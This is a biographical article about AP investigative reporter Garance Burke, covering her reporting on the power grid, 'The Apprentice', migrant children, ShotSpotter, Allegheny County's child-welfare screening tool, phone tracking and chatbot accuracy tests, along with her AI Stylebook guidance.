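# Garance Burke: Associated Press investigative reporter on technology and AI

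## From Mexico City to the AP's investigations of the border, to 2019

Garance Burke is an investigative journalist at The Associated Press (AP) in San Francisco who reports on artificial intelligence, surveillance and how governments use both. She first became widely known for stories about Donald Trump's conduct on the set of a television show and about migrant children in United States custody. Her later investigations of the global surveillance industry were part of the package that won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting. She has also written standards for how journalists cover and use AI, according to *Garance Burke*, her profile at CASBS, a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences where she holds a fellowship.

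The AP is a news agency whose stories many other outlets publish, so a reader may come across Burke's work in Fortune or on the site of a public radio station in Minnesota. She often shares a byline with other reporters, and shared bylines usually don't show who did which part, which makes individual credit hard to assign. Nearly three dozen journalists contributed to the immigration coverage for which the AP won a Robert F. Kennedy award in 2019, and the award entry put forward 11 of them, including Burke. "Burke found" is therefore often too strong, and "Burke and her colleagues found" is about as exact as anyone outside the AP can be.

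Burke later specialised in algorithmic accountability reporting, which investigates how automated systems make or guide decisions and whom they harm. The decisions may concern a job, a loan, a prison sentence or a medical treatment. In the abstract for *HAI Weekly Seminar with Garance Burke* (2020), a talk at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, she wrote that most newsrooms lacked the training to understand how algorithms work. Her own best-known stories until then had been about other subjects.

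### Training and early posts

Burke started out at El Financiero, a Mexican financial daily, and then worked in Mexico City for The Washington Post and The Boston Globe. Stanford HAI's *Garance Burke* lists her as a staff reporter at the Post, while 1619 Education's *Garance Burke* lists her as a "staff reporter/researcher" there.

She holds two master's degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, one in public policy from the Goldman School and one from the journalism school, where she specialized in documentary film. She has also taught data journalism there as a lecturer. Her work reflects both degrees, as some of her stories depend on counts from government records, and others ran with video or grew into film. FRONTLINE's *Garance Burke* lists Spanish and French among her languages.

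As the AP's Western data editor, Burke helped colleagues shape accountability stories. By the end of 2016 she was a national investigative reporter and had completed two prominent investigations.

### Hackers in the power grid

In December 2015, Burke and Jonathan Fahey published an investigation of how well the American electricity grid could withstand hackers, part of a yearlong AP project on the country's infrastructure. The AP conducted more than 120 interviews for the investigation and examined dozens of data sets, government reports and private analyses, according to KSL's full copy of the story, *AP Investigation*.

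Burke and Fahey's main finding was that, about a dozen times in a decade, foreign hackers had gained enough remote access to control the networks that run the power grid. None of these intrusions had caused the cascading blackouts that intelligence officials fear. The number came from "top experts" who would speak only anonymously, so readers cannot check it. The FBI did not fulfil the AP's Freedom of Information Act request for records of its investigations, and the Justice Department said there was no record of how often such cases had led to prosecution. One of the few specific incidents in the story, a hacker's takeover of a wind farm's controls in the summer of 2014, came from a former industry official who had read a report with the utility's name removed.

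The story's central case was better supported, because there were documents. Brian Wallace, a researcher at the security firm Cylance, was tracking malware that had hit a California university when he found servers holding more than 19,000 stolen files. They included passwords and 71 detailed engineering drawings from Calpine, a power producer with 82 plants. Experts told the AP that skilled attackers could have used this material to shut down generating stations, though Burke and Fahey did not report that anyone had done so.

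Calpine's spokesman, Brett Kerr, replied that the thieves had taken the files from a contractor and that the material was old, with some diagrams dating from 2002, and posed no threat. He would not say whether the plants' networks still had the same layout. Internet addresses in Tehran and scraps of Persian in the code pointed to Iran, but this evidence was circumstantial. Iran's mission to the United Nations did not answer questions. The Department of Homeland Security said it was coordinating efforts to strengthen the grid's defences, though its deputy secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, conceded that "we are not where we need to be."

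Burke and Fahey also included the views of people who think the threat is overstated, especially by those who make their living protecting companies from it. That objection casts some doubt on the figure of a dozen intrusions, since nobody outside the AP knows how many of the unnamed experts sell security, but it casts less doubt on the Calpine breach.

### "The Apprentice"

The second investigation began in 2016 as part of the AP's vetting of Donald Trump, then the Republican nominee for president. Editors had a long list of subjects to look into, including his behaviour behind the scenes of "The Apprentice", the reality show on which he had played the boss. A gossip item about one remark had caught their interest. Nobody ever substantiated it, but Burke found other remarks.

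By the AP's own account, Burke relied more on persistence than on data. Industry sites that list casts and crews were incomplete or out of date. Former staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and feared for their careers, or feared Trump. Burke traced people with unlisted numbers through social media, called and wrote repeatedly, and visited a few crucial sources at home on both coasts. The work took more than two months. Twenty-one people talked, 12 of them on the record and nine anonymously, according to The Week's *Former cast and crew of The Apprentice*.

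They said Trump rated female contestants by the size of their breasts and talked about which ones he would like to have sex with, according to CFJC Today's *AP* (2016), a copy of the October 3 story. Several people also recalled him interrupting business discussions in the boardroom to ask male contestants which of the women they would sleep with. Burke told NPR, in an interview available as Connecticut Public's *AP*, that some people had found Trump a great leader and a compassionate mentor, and that some women had taken the talk for playful banter. She agreed with the host that the accounts concerned remarks, with no touching or direct propositions.

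Trump's spokeswoman, Hope Hicks, wrote to the AP that the claims were false, outlandish and unsubstantiated, and that publicity-hungry, disgruntled former employees had made them up. The campaign declined an interview and would not answer the AP's specific questions.

Producers at the entertainment programme "Access Hollywood" said that after reading the AP's story, they searched their archive and found a 2005 tape of Trump making lewd remarks about being sexually aggressive toward women. The Washington Post and NBC made the tape public a month before the election. Some prominent Republicans withdrew their support, but Trump won. The link between the AP's story and the tape rests on the producers' account, which the AP has repeated, most recently in a 2024 story that Burke co-wrote, carried by ABC News as *A new account rekindles allegations that Trump disrespected Black people*. Because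 the tape comes from another programme, it does not confirm any particular anecdote from the boardroom of "The Apprentice". In 2024 a campaign spokesman, Steven Cheung, still dismissed the accusations about "The Apprentice" as "completely fabricated".

### Children in government custody

Burke had already covered the abuse of Central American migrant children in California before *Reporting Real News with Garance Burke*, UC Public Policy Channel's interview about her work in 2016. The subject became a national issue in May 2018, when the Trump administration announced "zero tolerance", a policy of criminally prosecuting everyone who crossed the border from Mexico illegally. Officers took children from parents who faced prosecution and reclassified the children as "unaccompanied". The children then went to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the Department of Health and Human Services,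 which usually cares for teenagers travelling alone.

By June the government had separated 2,342 children in this way, and officials told reporters that they did not know how many were under five. That month Burke and Martha Mendoza, an AP national writer who shared most of the later bylines with her, revealed that the youngest were being sent to at least three "tender age" shelters in South Texas. Axios' *Babies and other young migrants being housed in "tender age" shelters* (2018) credits them with the story. Lawyers and medical staff who had visited the shelters described the buildings as clean and safe but the children as hysterical, as MPR News' *At least 3 'tender age' shelters set up for child migrants* (2018) shows. Steven Wagner, a health department official, rejected the charge of inhumanity and said that the shelters had trained clinicians on staff and met state licensing standards.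 On June 20 Trump signed an order ending the separations. The United Nations, religious groups and lawmakers of both parties were already attacking the policy, so the order cannot be credited to the AP.

The order left open how the government would return the children it already held. That October, in *AP Investigation*, Burke and Mendoza examined the possibility that a state court might give a migrant child to an American family without telling the parents. They drew on immigration records, hundreds of court documents, and interviews in the United States and Central America. States usually seal custody cases, and the federal agencies kept no count of such adoptions, but a reporter who gives the right court a child's name and birth date can sometimes trace the case.

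*AP investigation* (2018), which MPR News published on October 9, recounts one case at length, that of Alexa. Border agents took her from her Salvadoran mother, Araceli Ramos Bonilla, when Alexa was two, and the government later deported Ramos alone. Alexa ended up with foster parents in Michigan, who had signed a promise not to seek custody. They came to believe that her mother had abused her. In December 2016, after a federal immigration judge had ordered that Alexa go home, they asked a local court for guardianship, and a judge there granted it temporarily after 28 minutes. Neither Ramos nor the girl's immigration lawyer knew of the hearing. The Justice Department then told the court that the guardianship violated federal law, and the foster parents gave up. Alexa, who had forgotten her Spanish, flew to El Salvador in February 2017.

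This one case is enough to prove that the gap exists, but not to show how often children fall into it. The reporters made clear that the separation dated from November 2015, under President Obama, and the mother and daughter were reunited. Burke and Mendoza did not name any child separated in 2018 whom a court had since given up for adoption. They argued that many more families were now at risk because the government had deported more than 300 parents without their children that summer, leaving them in Ramos's position.

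The Department of Homeland Security answered that such parents had made "a knowing decision" to leave their children. Many parents alleged that officials had coerced them into signing papers they did not understand, and Ramos said an agent had held her hand and forced her to sign. Bethany Christian Services, the agency that had placed Alexa, would not discuss her case. It said it tells foster parents they may not adopt migrant children, but acknowledged that American families had adopted nine of the 500 in its foster programme since the 1980s.

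The December story looks most like Burke's later work because it began with a data set. PBS credits it to Burke and Mendoza. The AP had obtained confidential government figures for the number of children in each shelter, detention centre and foster programme for nearly every week over 20 months. According to MPR News' *AP investigation* (2018), published on December 19, reporters checked the data by having a health department spokesman confirm a number of the shelter figures, contacting more than a dozen of the facilities, and comparing the data with counts that the AP and its partners had collected earlier.

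The government held 14,314 migrant children on December 17, 2018, up from 2,720 three months after Trump took office. About 5,400 of them were in three facilities that each held more than 1,000 children. At one of these, a tent camp in Tornillo, Texas, staff were allowed to fist-bump children but not hug them.

The number of children in custody grew because they stayed longer, not because more arrived. The resettlement office took in 49,100 children in fiscal year 2018, down from 59,170 in fiscal year 2016. The average stay was about 34 days in January 2016, around 60 in 2018, and 89 in October of that year. With 49,100 arrivals a year, a stay of 34 days keeps roughly 4,600 children in custody at any one time, and a stay of 89 days keeps roughly 12,000. The same calculation gives roughly 5,500 for fiscal 2016, so the AP's starting point of 2,720 was low, which makes the fivefold rise look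 steeper. The AP attributed the delays partly to stricter screening of the relatives who offered to take children in. The day before the story appeared, the administration had dropped one such rule, which required fingerprinting every adult in the household.

The department's spokesman, Mark Weber, did not dispute this account. He said large shelters were not the preferred option but were better than long stays in Border Patrol stations that were never meant for children.

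Six months later, on June 20, Attanasio, Burke and Mendoza (2019) reported in *A Dangerous Situation Is Unfolding for Kids at Border Detention Site* that some 250 infants, children and teenagers were being held at one of those stations, in Clint, Texas, without adequate food, water or sanitation. Some had been there for up to 27 days, although government rules set a limit of 72 hours. Three girls aged 10 to 15 said they were taking turns looking after a sick two-year-old.

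The evidence came second-hand from lawyers who had interviewed more than 60 of the children and who had access to the station under a court settlement on detention conditions. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that runs the Border Patrol, did not immediately respond to the allegations, but it had said in the preceding weeks that it was overwhelmed and needed more money from Congress.

For once, the division of labour behind a shared byline is public. Maks reported in *Action, uproar after AP exposes mistreatment of migrant kids*, citing a memo by the AP's managing editor, that a source whose trust Burke had built over several years contacted her. Cedar Attanasio, the correspondent in El Paso, met the lawyers and filmed the outside of the station. Mendoza called lawmakers and officials. Burke, with the lawyers' help, found parents of the young children inside. The three wrote through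 the night, and by the following Monday Mendoza and Burke had reported that the government was moving most of the children out.

### A resignation and three honours

The next day John Sanders, the acting head of Customs and Border Protection, resigned. This is probably what Burke's official biographies mean when they credit her work with prompting "a cabinet-level resignation" (CASBS) or "cabinet-level resignations" (Stanford HAI, FRONTLINE and 1619 Education). None of them names the person, but Sanders is the only official whose departure the AP has tied to her reporting. He ran an agency inside the Department of Homeland Security and was not in the cabinet, so "cabinet-level" is an exaggeration unless the biographies refer to someone else. The AP's report, republished by Truthdig as *U.S. Border Chief Abruptly Resigns Amid Public Outrage*, says he left "amid an uproar" over Clint, but not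 that he left because of it.

The honours are easier to establish, though they too went mostly to a group. The AP's staff was a finalist for the 2019 Pulitzer Prize in National Reporting, which The Wall Street Journal won. Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* praises coverage that exposed a government "overwhelmed by the logistics of caring for and tracking thousands of immigrant children". It lists four nominated stories by date, three of them dated within a day of the shelter, adoption and mass-detention stories. The AP's staff also won the Robert F. Kennedy award for domestic print journalism, for a series that RFK Human Rights lists as "Torn Apart: Immigration in the Era of Trump".

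The AP's first documentary with FRONTLINE, the investigative series on American public television, was "Kids Caught in the Crackdown". It featured Burke's reporting and won a News & Documentary Emmy in 2020. By then she had changed subjects. In April 2019, two months before the Clint story, Stanford HAI (2019) had announced a fellowship for her to study how reporters could investigate biased algorithms.

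## The Stanford fellowship and the investigations of predictive tools, 2019 to 2023

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ran the fellowship jointly with the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships, which have brought working journalists to the university since 1966. Burke and Pamela Chen, a creative director at Instagram, were the first to hold the joint fellowship. Burke took leave from the AP, according to OpenNews. Her fellowship began in September 2019, lasted ten months and came with an $85,000 stipend. Besides her research on biased algorithms, she planned to write new standards for the AP Stylebook, a guide to language and reporting practice that many newsrooms use.

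She made the case for the project in her seminar of February 21, 2020. She complained that newsrooms lacked training, and she wanted reporters to be able to ask the right questions about software that was already guiding crucial decisions. In the abstract, which Stanford HAI published, she wrote that algorithmic accountability reporting was growing fast but that nobody had yet set out its methods "in simple terms that most reporters can understand". She cited no survey of newsrooms and relied on her own experience as, in her words, one of few technically trained data journalists. The standards eventually became a chapter of the Stylebook.

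Back at the AP, Burke worked on "Tracked", a series about decisions driven by algorithms. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, supported it. Such stories can report an error rate, which measures how often a system is wrong, or a disparity, which is a difference in its results between groups. They can also describe a single harmful case, which proves only that the harm can happen. None of the main stories in the series gives an error rate.

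### ShotSpotter and Michael Williams

*Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* opened the series on August 19, 2021. The article was about ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system then installed in about 110 American cities. Burke, Mendoza, Juliet Linderman and Michael Tarm shared the byline. According to the Associated Press, Burke, Mendoza and Linderman had spent months contacting dozens of defence attorneys and reading thousands of documents, some of them confidential.

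ShotSpotter classifies sounds that have already happened, so it isn't strictly a predictive tool. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a loud noise, and software classifies it as a gunshot or something else, such as a firework or a backfiring car. A company employee then listens to the recording and confirms or changes the label. Police receive an alert with a street address, a map and coordinates, and the company can later prepare a more detailed analysis for court. According to court records, employees could also change the location or number of shots at the request of police. In a 2016 trial in Rochester, New York, a ShotSpotter engineer testified that an employee had reclassified helicopter sounds as a bullet because the police told them to.

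Williams, a 65-year-old Chicagoan, gave Safarian Herring, 25, a ride during a night of unrest in May 2020. He told police that another vehicle pulled up and someone shot Herring. Williams drove him to an emergency room, where Herring died a few days later. Police arrested Williams for murder that August, with no motive, eyewitness or gun on record. Prosecutors used video of his car running a red light and a ShotSpotter alert to argue that he had fired inside the car. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case in July 2021 at the request of prosecutors, who said they had insufficient evidence.

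ShotSpotter's system had labelled the noise a firecracker, and an employee relabelled it a gunshot. An engineer later changed the alert's street address by about a mile, to the road where Williams had been driving. The address change was weaker evidence against the company than it first seemed. After publication, ShotSpotter gave the AP the full original alert, and the AP issued a clarification, carried by ABC17 News, that the address had changed but the map location and coordinates had stayed around the same intersection. The company said the coordinates fell in a large park whose official address was a mile away.

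ShotSpotter's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told the AP that details about the artificial intelligence were "not really relevant" because human eyes and ears reviewed anything the company reported as a gunshot. The company insisted it had warned prosecutors not to rely on the system for shots inside vehicles or buildings, and pointed to its $33 million contract with the Chicago police. Williams's lawyer said prosecutors never passed on the warning.

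If Williams's account is true, the microphones may well have picked up a real gunshot. In that case, the mistake was using the alert to show who had fired and from where, which it could not do. So the story documents one grave harm, for which the prosecutors were at least partly at fault. Burke and her colleagues also reported that the system could miss gunfire directly under its microphones and mistake other noises for shots, but they had no figure for how often this happened. Clark acknowledged a small percentage of false positives.

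Sawyer (2021) reported in *Pulitzer Center Update August 24, 2021* that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon responded to the story by moving to question federal funding for such technology. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, switched the system off in September 2024, over the objections of the city council and of supporters who said it helped officers reach shootings that nobody had reported. Homicides in the areas that had sensors fell by about 32% between January and late September 2025. This decline is evidence against warnings of a surge in violence, but it doesn't show that removing the sensors helped, because fatal shootings fell by almost the same proportion citywide that year.

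In March 2026 Williams settled his lawsuit with Chicago for $500,000, without any finding that the city was responsible, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* (2026). He had not sued the company, now called SoundThinking. The company said it had brought about his release by telling prosecutors that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory. Chicago's 2026 budget includes $5 million that could pay for another gunshot detection system, from SoundThinking or a competitor.

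### How a family's records become a score

The second major investigation, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022), centred on a disparity. It examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. Sally Ho worked with Burke on all the child welfare stories.

The process starts with a call to the county's child protection hotline. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone reports physical or sexual abuse, and the tool is not used in that decision. The county may choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These make up about four in five reports. A call screener takes down the allegation, identifies everyone involved and checks their names against a county data warehouse. Its records have included past child welfare cases,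 births, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health treatment, jail and probation.

A statistical model then turns those records into a number from 1 to 20. Its developers, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, now of the University of North Carolina, built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. They searched about 800 pieces of information for those that best predicted what happened to the child afterwards. That version had two models, one to predict a new report within two years and the other to predict a removal from home in the same period. The screener saw the higher score and, if there were several children, the score of the child at greatest risk. The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious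 abuse or neglect.

The screener's display has also changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out the current rules in a research summary that April. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects no investigation. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and weighs it with everything else. Supervisors can override the preselected choice, and regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

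Two features of this design matter for the dispute over bias. The model forecasts a court-ordered removal, so it predicts how the authorities will act and only indirectly whether anyone will harm the child. It can also use only what public agencies have recorded. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the AP that the families they deal with would score higher than white middle-class people who have less contact with public systems. The developers left race out of the tool, but critics argue that records from public programmes can stand in for it.

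### The racial gap, and the people who narrowed it

Ho and Burke obtained the disparity figures from new research by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, which used data from the county. From August 2016 to May 2018, 32.5% of Black children reported as neglected received scores high enough to call for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. Social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

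Those disagreements narrowed the racial gap in investigations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the scores alone would have produced. The scores alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The researchers also watched and interviewed workers, who looked at the whole report and discounted records they thought irrelevant. One worker said that somebody's time in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' 2022 post about the research, which has the same title.

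The same study contains points in the county's favour. The gap was somewhat smaller when workers used the tool than when they had decided alone. The tool also predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, although the workers were weighing other things. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in investigation rates doesn't prove unfairness, since one group of children may face greater need or danger.

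Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, did not contest the figures in the AP story. She called the research "a hypothetical scenario" very different from how the county used the tool, saying that a person always made the decision. The county also objected that the data were old, and the researchers then repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. The developers have called such tools a moral imperative and argued that they can guard against workers' biases. But in an unpublished analysis that the county gave the AP, the developers found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity".

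The county confirmed one outright failure, a technical glitch that for more than two years had sometimes shown screeners scores that were too high or too low. A later study, which the county cites, found that workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, better than the faulty ones they were shown. This is good evidence that they weren't simply obeying the software, but it doesn't show how many families the glitch affected.

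Ten days after publication, the county posted a rebuttal that accused the AP of several inaccuracies. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' older web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also lists a response by Carnegie Mellon researchers. The county says the response addresses inaccuracies in the AP's report about their work.

Evidence since then has mostly favoured the county. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises a Stanford study that the county commissioned. The study found that investigations became less common for low-scoring children and more common for high-scoring ones. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals appeared to close, but neither change was statistically significant. The period compared also included other policy changes and the pandemic.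 A separate study of the county by Rittenhouse and colleagues found significant reductions in the racial gaps, of 46% for investigations and 73% for removals. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found that the gap in investigations halved.

All of this is consistent with the Carnegie Mellon figures, which describe what the early scores would have done on their own, but it weakens the AP's larger suggestion that the tool could harden racial disparities, at least in a county where people still make the decision. It is therefore important to know how they use the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, a study of caseworkers' recorded discussions, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Allegheny's tool was still in use in October 2026, according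 to the county's current page.

### Oregon and the Justice Department

Oregon built its own screening tool, inspired by Allegheny's, and introduced it in 2018. On May 19, 2022, three weeks after the AP story, the state told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families the state investigated. Ho and Burke (2022) first reported the decision on June 2 in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

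The timing suggests that the AP had some influence, and Wyden had contacted the state again after reading the story. But a spokesman, Jake Sunderland, said officials had long been considering a change, and would not say what disparities had prompted it. Unlike Allegheny's tool, Oregon's drew only on child welfare records and included a "fairness correction", so the Pittsburgh figures could not show that Oregon's scores were biased. The replacement, Structured Decision Making, is a checklist that workers fill in by hand. Allegheny County cites a Californian study, led by Putnam-Hornstein, in which a statistical model was more accurate than that checklist at identifying children who later entered foster care. The study doesn't settle which method is fairer.

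On January 31, 2023, Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that civil rights lawyers at the Justice Department had been scrutinising the Allegheny tool over disability concerns. Three people anonymously described their conversations with the lawyers, and two of them said the lawyers had cited the AP's investigation when urging them to file formal complaints. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had heard nothing from the federal government.

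The AP had obtained records of hundreds of variables behind the scores. At various times they had included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and whether anyone in the family received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that supports people with disabilities. The county replied that this information "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents might need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such data measure what people cannot change, and that social workers should look at behavior instead. Both points could be true. If the system has long removed children from disabled parents too readily, disability will predict removal, and a model trained on those removals will repeat the pattern.

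In March 2023 the reporters told the story of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have developmental disabilities. The couple had taken their baby daughter to hospital when she stopped drinking her bottles and became dehydrated. Child welfare officials put her in foster care, and she was still there more than a year later. When a social worker asked Andrew how often he fed her, he answered literally, twice a day, and did not manage to explain that three other relatives fed her too. In *Not magic*, Ho and Burke reported that the department was now investigating whether the county's use of the tool discriminated against people with disabilities.

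The Hackneys could not find out their score or even confirm that the county had calculated one, though the county said that calculating a score was standard for neglect allegations. A report about a dehydrated infant might have led to an investigation without any software. Their case is strong evidence that parents can learn little about the tool, but it does little to establish that the tool caused them to lose custody of their daughter. The AP had been more open about this limit in its earlier story, which said that reporters could not identify any family the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation because family court proceedings are private.

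The family's lawyer, Robin Frank, said the investigation formally began that February, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. The Hackney story reported an investigation already under way, so an AP account can't be right to credit it with "launching a civil rights investigation". The April 2022 story is more likely to have helped start the investigation.

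### Phone advertising data

Between the child welfare stories, Burke and Jason Dearen investigated Fog Data Science, a small Virginia company that sold police a tool for tracking cellphones. They published their findings on September 1 in *How an obscure cellphone tracking tool provides police 'mass surveillance'* (Burke and Dearen, 2022). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained thousands of pages of records through freedom of information requests and shared them with the AP. The AP separately searched a database of government spending and found about 40 contracts between Fog and nearly two dozen agencies.

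Every smartphone has an advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the device without knowing its owner's name. Many apps contain hidden tracking software that records this number together with the phone's location. Data brokers buy these records and resell them. Fog's product, Fog Reveal, let police search hundreds of billions of them, from 250 million devices, through a web portal. An officer could enter the coordinates of a crime scene, see which devices had been nearby, and trace one device's movements over at least the previous 180 days. The addresses where a phone spent its nights and working days could soon reveal who owned it. A Missouri official wrote in 2019 that competent investigators "should be able to figure out the owner".

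Police need a warrant to get this kind of information from Google or Apple, and may wait days or weeks. Fog charged as little as $7,500 a year, and some agencies searched without a warrant. Matthew Broderick, a Fog managing partner, told the AP that the company filled a gap for underfunded departments, had no access to personal information and used commercially available data. In an updated version of the story by Dearen and Burke, he added that police did not need warrants for such data and should treat it only as a lead. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for records revealing where a phone's user has been, but courts were still deciding how broadly that ruling applied. Starbucks and Waze, whose apps Fog had named as sources, denied any relationship with the company.

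It is unclear how useful Fog was. Kevin Metcalf, an Arkansas prosecutor, credited it with helping to find the killer of a nurse, Sydney Sutherland, but the court records that the AP examined did not mention it. Metcalf was not a neutral source, since Fog sponsored a nonprofit he led and a Fog executive chaired its board. Maryland's state police said Fog had not helped to solve any crimes. In a Missouri murder case, investigators used it to reconstruct the movements of a phone near the scene, but the phone belonged to the victim's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing.

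The babysitter comes closest to being a harmed individual in the story, but Burke and Dearen reported no consequences for her beyond the search itself. They also reported no error rate or disparity. They documented that police could buy months of people's movements and that defence lawyers seldom learned when they had. This finding holds even if the tool works well, since more accurate data makes the intrusion greater. Their information about the tool's customers dates from 2022, when Greensboro, North Carolina, had let its subscription lapse and neighbouring Rockingham County had just renewed. Burke returned to mass location records in 2025, reporting on the Border Patrol's tracking of drivers.

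Stanford HAI lists predictive tools and facial recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic among the subjects Burke took up after the fellowship. On November 6, 2023, Ho and Burke published a story about one of the few algorithms for adoption. According to Fortune's headline, the algorithm was the idea of a pastor's wife who had recruited a data scientist from the dating site eharmony. By then Burke had also begun to report on chatbots.

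## Standards for reporters and stories on generative AI, 2023 and 2024

The Stylebook chapter that Burke had planned at Stanford came out on August 17, 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She led the work on it, according to Meir's announcement for the AP, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. A day earlier, the AP had issued separate rules for its own staff. These encouraged journalists to become familiar with generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, but barred them from using it to create publishable content (Bauder, 2023). The announcement credits Burke only with the guidance on covering AI.

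According to that guidance, a story about an AI tool should explain how the tool works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who profits from it and which communities it may harm. Burke and her colleagues had already asked most of these questions about ShotSpotter and the Allegheny tool. The chapter also includes technical questions for developers, ten definitions and some common mistakes. These mistakes include quoting a company on the power of its product without checking the claim, and writing only about far-off futures while neglecting present problems.

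The chapter also tells journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them, and to remember that people with their own biases and aims built them. This is hard to do consistently because the field's ordinary vocabulary is full of human terms, such as "hallucination" for made-up output presented as fact. Even the headline of Burke's 2024 story about the transcription model Whisper used the phrase "invents things" to describe the tool.

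The AP has kept revising the chapter, and expanded it in the Stylebook's 58th edition in May 2026 (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). New entries cover "AI slop", a term for certain low-quality, mass-produced material, and "AI agent", a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution.

### Burke's own advice

On July 8, 2024, Burke spoke for 45 minutes on the podcast Newsroom Robots about how to investigate AI. Host Nikita Roy's episode notes list algorithmic bias and the data behind it, ways to report on how systems perform, AI's effect on elections, and the need for balanced coverage that avoids hype. *How to report on AI in elections* (Ennis, 2024) quotes Burke on several of these subjects in an account of a class she gave for the International Center for Journalists, apparently in late 2023.

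Burke told the class that reporters should explain AI systems clearly and let readers judge whether the technology is good or bad. She advised starting with basic questions. She said engineers tend to assume that journalists never really understand, so they will gladly explain a system from the beginning, and reporters should let them. She suggested that reporters in places without a technology industry turn to academics and digital rights groups.

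She also warned reporters not to "fall for the myth that computers can think on their own." Her warning goes further than the Stylebook's rule, which covers only how to write about AI. People disagree about whether any AI system thinks, and a reporter can follow the rule without taking a side.

Burke's other main advice was to build stories around people rather than code, and she cited the AP's reporting on the Allegheny tool as an example. Ennis adds that the Biden administration contacted the AP's sources and included their concerns in its AI Bill of Rights. The White House published that document in October 2022, so only the first Allegheny story, from April of that year, could have influenced it.

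In 2023 Burke gave a conference talk about the chapter. According to the abstract, published by GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, reporters should investigate AI models as well as their effects. For her three best-known stories on generative AI, however, other people did the testing and the AP reported the results.

### Chatbots on race and medicine

The first of the three, by Burke and Matt O'Brien, appeared on October 20, 2023. Researchers at Stanford's medical school had asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Several questions were about discredited beliefs, such as that Black people have thicker skin or need a separate formula for kidney function. All four models repeated false racial claims at least some of the time, though the answer to the same question could be correct on one try and false on the next. OpenAI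 and Google said they were working to reduce bias, and Google told people not to rely on Bard for medical advice. Adam Rodman, a Boston doctor who had studied GPT-4 as an aid to diagnosis, objected that no sensible doctor would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. The researchers chose questions about known myths, so their results show that the models could repeat such claims, but not how often patients or doctors would encounter them.

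### Chatbots and voters

On February 27, 2024, during the presidential primaries, Burke reported on a test of chatbots' answers to questions that voters might ask. The test was run by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom founded by the journalist Julia Angwin, and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton led by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. In January they brought election officials from both parties and AI experts to Columbia University, where an AP journalist watched them work.

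The testers used custom software to send the same 26 questions to five models at once: GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. They then judged whether each of the 130 answers was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. They found about half inaccurate and 40% harmful. In the project's own results, GPT-4 did best, with about one inaccurate answer in five, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each got more than 60% wrong.

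Some of these errors could have kept people from voting. Nevada had allowed voters to register on election day since 2019, but four of the five models gave a registration deadline weeks before it. When asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini responded that no such voting precinct existed.

Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had reached the models through the connections that software developers use, not through the public chatbots. The objection has some force, since a company can add instructions or links to official information to its public chatbot, and the error rates may not have matched what voters saw. But other businesses build products on those developer connections, and a false answer about registration is just as false there. Anthropic largely conceded the point, saying it did not train its model often enough to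 give current information about particular elections and would start directing such questions to a reliable source. A more serious limit is that the organisers and their guests chose the questions, so the results don't show how often an ordinary voter's question would have got a wrong answer.

Burke had not expected chatbots to matter in every election. In her class for journalists, she described a campaign she had followed in the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, in southern Mexico, where the winners handed out T-shirts and bags of beans to people who needed them.

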